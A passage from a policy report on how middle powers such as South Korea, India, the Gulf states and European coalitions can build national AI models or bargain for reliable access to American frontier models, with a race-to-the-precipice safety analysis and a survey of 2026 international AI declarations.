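The mission's best-known model is from Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. In April 2025 the government chose the company to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. Full use would provide about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek needed for V3's final training run. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen, a group of public universities, presented Param2, which has 17 billion.

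Both teams trained their models from scratch and designed them for India's many official languages. Sarvam also emphasises speech, because many Indians would rather talk to a public service than type. These are sensible priorities for a government that wants cheap services for over a billion people. General benchmarks are a poor measure of success on these priorities, since most are in English. But Sarvam had more compute than DeepSeek used for V3 and did not produce a model of similar standing, so a shortage of chips was probably not India's only obstacle. Experienced researchers and good training data in Indian languages are scarce too.

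### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can offer American companies money, land and cheap energy, and they want American chips in return. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes the Stargate site, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the whole campus would cost about $220 billion. That amount would buy nearly all the computing in Leicht's plan for a coalition frontier developer, but most of the campus's computing is for American companies.

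The chips come with conditions:

- **Investment in America.** The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.
- **Distance from China.** G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, has said it will not buy from Huawei.
- **Licences.** In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting rules. That is about 8 per cent of the number at Colossus 2.

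These conditions leave Washington able to slow the Gulf's growth by refusing the next licence.

CNAS finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment worldwide, but its totals mix money already spent with money only announced. It lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud at $3.54 billion with just over 4,000 Nvidia chips, or nearly $900,000 a chip. The cloud itself probably cost much less, because $3.54 billion equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its entire 2025–2027 digital strategy. The strategy's stated aim is to make Abu Dhabi the first fully "AI-native government" by 2027.

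The Emirates have trained models of their own for longer than most countries. Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, was among the best open-weight models of its day. Its successors have been much smaller, with up to 34 billion parameters in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family. Other Emirati teams have made Arabic models and the K2 series. Falcon's early success shows that a new team with money and chips can get near the open-weight leaders, but the Emirates lost that position as Chinese developers improved.

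Saudi Arabia started later. Its ALLaM models focus on Arabic, and some early versions were built on Llama 2. Humain released a 34-billion-parameter version in August 2025. The company's larger ambition is to sell computing power. It plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which would cost about $84 billion at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt. In 2025 it agreed to build a 500-megawatt site with xAI, a far bigger commitment to an American developer's models than anything it has announced for ALLaM.

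### Which route has come closest

| Country | Public money | Computing | Leading national model | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $350 million for the contest, $3.5 billion proposed for the frontier project | About 1,000 B200s per team, 10,000 Vera Rubin chips planned | Motif 3 | A model close to China's best |
| Japan | About $6.4 billion over five years, as reported in 2025 | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips at SoftBank | Sarashina, PLaMo | AI for industry and robots |
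| India | $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 shared chips | Sarvam 105B | Indian languages and cheap public services |
| United Arab Emirates | No reliable total | Licences for up to 35,000 GB300s at G42 | Falcon, K2 | Hosting compute and automating government |
| Saudi Arabia | No reliable total | Licences for up to 35,000 GB300s at Humain | ALLaM | Selling compute and serving Arabic speakers |

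South Korea's reliance on domestic industry has produced the most capable models. Its companies had trained language models before ChatGPT, and the contest pushed them to publish new ones on a fixed schedule. Money alone does not explain Motif's success, since it is a young start-up rather than one of the conglomerates. The Gulf states have access to far more capital but have not produced a model that scores as well.

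South Korea leads the other middle powers, but that does not put it near the frontier. In late November, Artificial Analysis compared 15 selected models across six professional fields, and all 15 came from American or Chinese companies. It has revised its index since August, so Motif's 47 points cannot be compared with the scores of newer models. South Korea's next test is whether a team with 10,000 chips can catch up with Chinese developers, who will keep improving while the team waits for the chips to arrive.

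Building models for local languages is cheaper and more likely to meet its goals, because a model can be good at Tamil or Arabic without being the best at programming. But global developers are improving in these languages too, so a national model has to stay better or more private to keep its users. Hosting compute brings income, and nearby data centres would help in a shortage, but hosting does little for a country that loses access to foreign models unless it also controls the chips and has a model ready to run on them.

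## Bargaining for access through supply chains and contracts

A state that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to bargain for reliable use of one. Several middle powers make things that American developers cannot do without, and others can offer electricity, land or a large market. These advantages are hard to turn into access that would survive another order like the one of June 2026. Most threats would hurt the country making them before they hurt an American developer, and no American company can promise to disobey its government.

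### What a supplier could withhold

The strongest chokepoint is ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The company makes about 70 a year. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* why nobody has copied them. A laser in each machine heats tin droplets to 220,000 degrees to produce the EUV light, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors that direct it.

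No government has yet withheld such a product from the United States to get access to AI. The times below are rough estimates based on how factories make chips.

| Product | Main supplier | Who would suffer first | When American developers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | ASML and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea | After a year or more |
| Parts and repairs for EUV machines | ASML | The same | After several months |
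| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | The two suppliers and Nvidia | After one to three months |
| Finished AI processors | TSMC, Taiwan | TSMC and Nvidia | After several weeks |
| Wafers and chipmaking chemicals | Japanese companies | Chip factories, mostly in East Asia | When the factories' stocks ran out |

If the Netherlands stopped delivering EUV machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and American developers would notice only when new factories opened late. Most of the withheld machines would have gone to Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would harm two possible partners and ASML, their own most valuable technology company, long before they harmed OpenAI. A Korean memory embargo would work faster, because Nvidia cannot finish an AI processor without the memory packaged beside it.

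Even then, existing data centres would keep running. The growth rates used earlier to explain China's lag give an idea of the damage. If developers normally increase their training compute 4.5-fold a year, a six-month halt in new chips would leave them with slightly less than half of what they had planned. The resulting delay would be:

3.2 months × log₂(√4.5) ≈ 3.5 months

Losing three and a half months would hurt American companies, but they would still have the world's best models, except perhaps for China's. The embargo would also stop the supply of Nvidia chips to the countries that imposed it. It would help Chinese developers, who get some of their chips from Huawei, so Washington would probably treat it as a hostile act.

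### The American parts in a Dutch machine

ASML depends on the United States almost as much as American chip designers depend on ASML. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded early research on the technology. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose makes tools that find defects. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to America's suppliers, the US government could block shipments of the light sources, and ASML could not build EUV machines for any customer.

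Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2022 it wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced controls in June.

Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch leverage. The former American officials said they had held back from pressing the Dutch mainly because President Biden valued alliances. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several thought they should have pushed harder. The Dutch had appeared to have leverage because the United States restricted its own equipment makers first, while ASML kept shipping to China for months. Those shipments helped to double China's share of ASML's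 sales from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

The Dutch never threatened to cut off American chipmakers' suppliers, so this case cannot show how Washington would react to such a threat. It is still a bad sign for countries that hope to copy ASML's position, because the officials who should have worried about that position did not.

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs a product the great power cannot easily replace, must lose less from a cut-off than the great power does, and must withstand retaliation long enough. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. China came closer to meeting all three with rare earths. Within weeks of its October 2025 export controls, the United States agreed to a truce in which both sides suspended some restrictions. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would find it much harder to hold out because they rely on American military protection.

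Washington has many ways to retaliate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns countries that tolerate evasion that the bureau may restrict their imports, require licences for chips or downgrade their status under American export controls. The bureau could use the same measures in a dispute over models. Brookings also points to tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds.

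Allied countries can also lose their chokepoints. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview summarised by Reed, advises allied manufacturers to modernise their factories to work closely with frontier models, because otherwise the United States will rebuild the capacity at home. That would take many years for EUV machines but less time for ordinary industrial parts.

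### Leicht's coercion shield

Leicht thinks chokepoints have limited value in normal times and would use them only to protect the $500 billion joint frontier project's supply of American chips. If Washington stopped selling the chips, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield".

The demand is modest, because Washington would only have to keep allowing sales that Nvidia wants to make. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the coalition, since it could not make chips without the coalition's supplies. Leicht also assumes that American officials would expect the project to fail and would rather tolerate it than endanger their own supply chain. That assumption weakens as the project nears success, which is when it would need the most chips.

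guywj would use the same leverage earlier and for something else. A coalition would pool its chokepoints to bargain for access to American models, and consider building its own only if that failed. This is far cheaper, but chips are easier to bargain for than models. A chip keeps working after delivery, so the threat has to hold only until the shipment arrives. Remote access needs protection every day.

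Leicht prefers an approach that relies less on threats. The United States would build the models, and its allies would supply parts, factories and data centres in return for access. Such "compute-for-access" deals would give the host country some immediate leverage, because its government could refuse electricity to a data centre that no longer served its citizens. The government would then lose the rent and probably all future investment, so it could credibly threaten this only in a serious crisis.

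### What an access agreement would need

Ordinary subscriptions give a country little security because the developer sets the terms and often changes its prices and products. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover the models ministries use and set guarantees for private buyers. Four clauses would matter most in a shortage or a cut-off.

| Clause | What it would guard against | What a US export order could still do |
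|---|---|---|
| Domestic hosting | Crowded data centres abroad | Make the developer stop serving or updating the site |
| Notice period | A sudden commercial withdrawal | Take effect at once |
| Weights in escrow | A developer that goes bankrupt or ends the service | Forbid anyone to release the weights to a foreigner |
| Priority in a shortage | A developer that favours other customers | End the service altogether |

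A notice period would bind the developer but not the Commerce Department. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning in June, so it could not have given a hospital 90 days' notice. A promise of priority in a shortage is similarly weak, even without an export order, because the US government can require companies to fill defence orders first.

Escrow would offer the most protection but be the hardest to obtain. A trusted third party would hold an encrypted copy of the weights and release it if the developer failed or cut the customer off. Businesses have long made such arrangements for ordinary software. But a frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and every extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

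The US government also has a much stronger legal case for controlling weights than for controlling a model's answers. If the copy was in California, an order would keep it there. If it was already in Ottawa with American permission, nobody could delete it remotely, but Canada would risk losing its supply of chips by using it against the US government's wishes. The developer would also have to keep replacing the copy because it would become outdated quickly. At the current pace, a year-old model handles tasks about a tenth as long as the newest one.

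A contract can still reduce the damage from an order. The developer could promise to move customers to an older model that the order did not cover, as Anthropic could in June, and to help them transfer their data to another supplier. Only the US government could promise not to issue the order. The "trusted partners" idea discussed at Evian could have become such a promise, but a treaty or an act of Congress would be safer.

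### What governments have signed so far

The published agreements are much weaker than this. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is explicitly not legally binding. OpenAI has also made "Stargate" deals to build data centres with several countries, but Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a national economy. Under a plan that SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025, German public bodies would use OpenAI's models hosted in data centres run by an SAP subsidiary. This is closer to domestic hosting, but the subsidiary uses Microsoft technology, so the hosting would also depend on an American company.

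Leicht thinks the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 came closest to the right model, because it combined investment in data centres with wider cooperation. Washington suspended work on the deal in December 2025 during disputes over other trade issues, including food standards, which suggests that even a close ally cannot keep AI separate from the rest of its relationship with the United States.

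Some governments have bargained for chips rather than access to models. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) that Qatar could buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The chips would let Qatar run any open-weight model, but they do not give it a right to use Claude or GPT.

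### Complete packages and Pax Silica

Washington also wants to sell allies complete AI systems. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to offer hardware, data storage, models, security and applications as one package. Chinese companies and technology are excluded, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times the department's estimate and that officials worried they had too few staff for the work.

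The department chose the first 33 groups in November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. Salesforce's package, for example, includes its cloud service, its own models and some from other developers. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal, which only has to cover the layers the buyer needs.

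These benefits help the seller get a licence, but they do not stop the government from withdrawing it. A buyer of a complete package may also become more dependent, because it would have to replace everything at once. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, think the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

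Countries can also join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing and models. By September it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June after France at first objected. Washington announced an expansion that month (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

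Joining Pax Silica may limit a government's other partnerships. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which warns governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could cover other alliances, such as one between Japan and the EU. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter.

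### Coalitions, and why members might leave

Chatham House's February 2026 paper describes four approaches for middle powers. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several suppliers. The Netherlands is the clearest example of specialisation, and the United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States in return for chips and data centres. The EU shares supercomputers among its members, while Japan hedges by combining American models and chips with Japanese ones.

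Each approach is vulnerable to separate deals with Washington. A country that specializes in one product can trade it for a private exemption and abandon the partners who relied on it. Aligning with Washington is itself a separate deal, and it weakens every other country's bargaining position. Hedging lasts only until Washington offers much better terms to countries that drop their other suppliers.

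Sharing is hurt most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five countries bargain together, and each expects concessions worth €5 billion a year, which would cost Washington €25 billion a year in total. Washington instead offers one country €6 billion to leave the group. The other four then have less leverage and settle for €1 billion each. Washington pays only €10 billion, the country that left gets €1 billion more than it expected, and each of the others gets €4 billion less. Each country therefore has a reason to leave before another one does.

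A September 2026 Brookings proposal, "modular sovereignty", would have Europe, Japan and South Korea share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing, while each keeps control of how it uses AI. Members would also commit part of their public purchasing to one another's companies. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 per cent would be €20 billion, twice the public money for the gigafactories. A country that stopped contributing would lose access to the shared computers and the contracts.

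In the example, this would deter members from leaving if those benefits were worth more than €1 billion a year to each of them. But Washington could raise its offer to €21 billion and still pay no more than it would have paid the five members if they had stayed united. The rules would also be weakest at the start, when the coalition had few computers and contracts to take away. Brookings suggests beginning with Noetra, a Japanese project on AI for robots and industry that has 44 investors. Noetra plans to use 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would also be exposed to American export controls.

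Brookings opposes using lithography or memory as a threat, because that would provoke the confrontation the coalition is meant to avoid. It prefers to make each side's dependence on the other more visible. That approach is sensible for countries that need American protection, but it gives Washington less reason to grant them access than guywj's plan would.

García-Herrero and Dutta call their version "coordinated specialisation". They scored seven economies on 11 layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI, and found that strengths rarely overlap. The EU and India are good at making rules but weak in production, while Taiwan is the reverse. Each member would therefore contribute what it does best to a shared system. But specialisation also makes a member's departure more damaging. If one of five countries with similar computing capacity leaves, the others lose about a fifth of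 the total, but if the only chipmaker leaves, they lose all their chip production.

### Britain's part

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. As British technology secretary in April, Liz Kendall had already promised to work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada combine their expertise, resources and standards to put AI to use faster.

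Britain's wish to stay close to Washington makes it a useful go-between but a doubtful member of any coalition that might have to threaten the United States. It also has other diplomatic plans. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, which would need American and Chinese support.

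Testing may be the best thing for Britain to share. Its AI Security Institute has more experience of examining frontier models than most governments, and partners could use its results to decide which models to buy or keep in reserve. Members would gain little by leaving such an arrangement, so it should be easier to hold together than an embargo. However, the institute needs the developers' permission to test unreleased American models.

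## Whether more frontier developers would make AI safer or more dangerous

A middle power that built a frontier model would affect other countries' safety as well as its own access to AI. Developers with a close rival have reason to test less and release sooner, so a newcomer might make a serious accident more likely. The newcomer might also keep one country or company from becoming too powerful. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how close the newcomer gets to the leader and how much the two distrust each other.

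### A model of the race

The best-known formal argument against more developers is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

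Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which is then its own chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking pays when:

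s − d > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d ÷ e

The leader can therefore take precautions up to *d* ÷ *e*, or full precautions if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit and explain that above it, the follower's gain from winning outweighs the extra risk.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from staying behind, so it would overtake. If a new rival cuts the lead to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into units of safety.

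### When an extra team matters

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
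| Only their own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk at higher values of μ. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 4, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

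The risk is always lowest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Published test scores could therefore make a race more dangerous by letting a developer see that a rival is close. But secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams. A Korean or European fast follower a year behind would not change that gap, but Leicht's $500 billion project would if it succeeded. The effect of a new developer also depends on whether the teams are companies or states. The leading American companies already have close rivals in each other, so one more would make little difference. But the United States as a whole is four to eight months ahead of China, and a third state at the frontier could remove most of that lead. The model therefore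 gives the most reason for concern if governments take over their developers and race as nations.

The model gives every team the same enmity, which describes allies poorly, but its reasoning extends to rivals with different attitudes. Suppose a hostile rival is 0.2 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.5, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4. An allied newcomer is only 0.05 behind, but its enmity is 0.1, which would allow a safety level of 0.5. The leader can stay at 0.4, so the newcomer does not reduce safety. If the ally's enmity then rises to 0.5, the leader has to drop to 0.1. An allied developer is much less dangerous than a hostile one, so Washington has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, not to alienate its allies with another order like the one of June 2026.

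### What the model leaves out

The model has no treaties, laws or shared safety research. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as remedies, and some of these are easy to add to the example in which the lead is 0.05 and enmity is 0.5:

- **A treaty.** Without one, the leader expects 0.1 and the follower 0.05. If both kept to complete safety, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5, ten times as much each. But the follower could secretly lower its safety to just under 0.95, win, and get almost twice what the treaty gives it. The treaty works only if inspectors can catch this in time.
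- **A law.** If every team had to keep a safety level of at least 0.5, the follower could not undercut the leader by going lower. The leader could then keep nearly 0.55 instead of 0.1.
- **Shared safety research.** If better methods halved the speed that each precaution costs, the leader could take twice as many precautions.

The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. Developers have so far released one model after another without any developer gaining a permanent advantage, which leaves time to learn from small failures. But each additional developer could have its own accident or have its model weights stolen. If each developer had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe among three developers would be nearly 3 per cent, even if none of them were racing.

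### The case for a third developer

Supporters of a third developer worry less about accidents than about who controls frontier AI. Leicht describes a future in which frontier systems threaten the state's monopoly on violence and their owners become as powerful as any nation. A country without such a system would be at the owners' mercy.

In the race model, that amounts to saying *e* is close to 1. Suppose a country can stay out of a race whose leader is 0.2 ahead, or enter and lead by 0.05. At enmity of 0.5, staying out is worth 0.2 and entering is worth 0.1, because the closer race makes disaster more likely. Entering is better only if *e* is above 0.75. Entering and coming second is worse than staying out, unless *e* is 1 and both are worth nothing. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a good reason for a country to compete only if it expects to win and thinks a foreign success would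 be nearly as bad as a disaster. Most European governments are asking for more American AI, so they do not behave as if they thought an American success would be that bad.

The case for a third developer is stronger if several developers can succeed. Three of similar strength could check one another, and customers could leave one that abused its position. But the third would have to stay near the frontier for years, and it could also concentrate power in the countries that back it, because Leicht's coalition would put its money, its security services and much of its talent behind one company.

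A frontier developer could also give its backers a voice in any agreement to slow down AI development. The United States and China could not safely make such an agreement if a European project was free to carry on, so they would have to include Europe. That would benefit Europe, but the agreement would need another government's consent and inspectors in another place. The Netherlands and South Korea can already claim a voice because any limit on computing power would need their cooperation on chipmaking machines and memory.

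The most attractive argument is that a democratic coalition could hold its developer to stricter rules. In the earlier example, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and a newcomer 0.05 behind can overtake only by dropping its own safety level below 0.35. A law that reliably kept the newcomer above 0.35 would remove the danger, however hostile the newcomer was.

The governments enforcing the law would also own the company, which creates a conflict of interest. Leicht wants each member to appoint a "project czar", a senior official with a team of experts on frontier AI policy. The czar would warn the project when it came near limits the government would not move, and warn the government when the government was about to hold the project back. The czar would probably have to do both while an American rival was pulling ahead. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose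 models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it exempts AI used exclusively for defence or national security. The Act also covers American models sold in Europe, so Europe can apply its rules without having its own frontier developer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers expect threats to restrain a race better than promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project through cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and propose making it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation,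 building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

In the race model, sabotage would remove the reward for winning by cutting corners. In practice, states would find it hard to rely on sabotage, because a bid for dominance is much less obvious than a missile launch. The same training run could produce a better office assistant or a system that designs its own successor. A state would have to choose between attacking constantly on first suspicion and waiting for proof that may come too late. Developers can also spread training over many sites and copy the finished weights, so an attack may only delay them.

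The threat also has to be believable. Leaders may doubt that anyone would order a strike on a nuclear power's territory, because it could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

A third developer makes deterrence less stable. If a training run failed, its owner would have to consider two foreign suspects instead of one, as well as an ordinary software fault. The newcomer might also be an easy target, because France is the only core member of Leicht's proposed coalition that has nuclear weapons. A state does not need a frontier model to sabotage someone else's, so deterrence is a better argument for spending on intelligence and cyber forces than for creating a new developer.

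### The September statement

States without frontier developers have mostly tried to influence those that have them through joint declarations. In September 2026, leaders from Europe, Africa, Asia and elsewhere published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has three demands:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
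2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The first list of signatories covers the president of the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined, or the count may include Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, Britain,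 France, Japan and India had not signed.

The statement is not binding. Testing becomes mandatory only when a country writes it into law, and none of the signatories is home to a frontier developer. They could require tests before a foreign model goes on sale, but a developer might respond by launching late in those countries or not at all. Governments that have spent the year asking for faster access to American models would find that hard to accept.

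Demanding verification is still right if the race model is even roughly correct, because in that model a treaty fails as soon as one side can cheat undetected. Evaluators would do the most good by checking developers' safety precautions. Publishing which developer is a few weeks ahead could do harm, although public rankings already reveal most of that.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, France, Britain and Japan signed a narrower text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI.

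The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models. A new developer would add to that danger if it published its weights. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings.

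Unlike the September statement, these promises cover two of the three leading American companies. Google, the third, did not sign the declaration, and neither did Meta. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the United States and China to join the same AI agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four principles, which are set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under these principles, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong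 and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check them. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would go well beyond testing finished models, and it would help most with the risk that worried him, AI that improves itself before public release. Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on the company's own use of AI. Burnham answered that leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed, but it is easier for a company to support rules in general than to give inspectors details its competitors would like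 to see.

Nobody has signed the compact, because there is no agreed text yet. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Britain will then host the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

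### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China joined neither declaration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, so Washington was at least willing to talk, but its own priorities are different. During the American presidency, the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN meeting in July at which a White House adviser also spoke mainly about adoption and growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

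Testing before release is the most likely common ground between the United States and China. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls it their strongest point of agreement. Washington has its voluntary framework, and the Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release. But the lab's rule does not bind China's other developers, and neither arrangement lets one country check what the other is doing.

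Burnham calls the four principles "guardrails", a word taken from President Trump, which may make them easier for Washington to accept. A text that both powers can sign will probably be weaker than one Britain would write alone.
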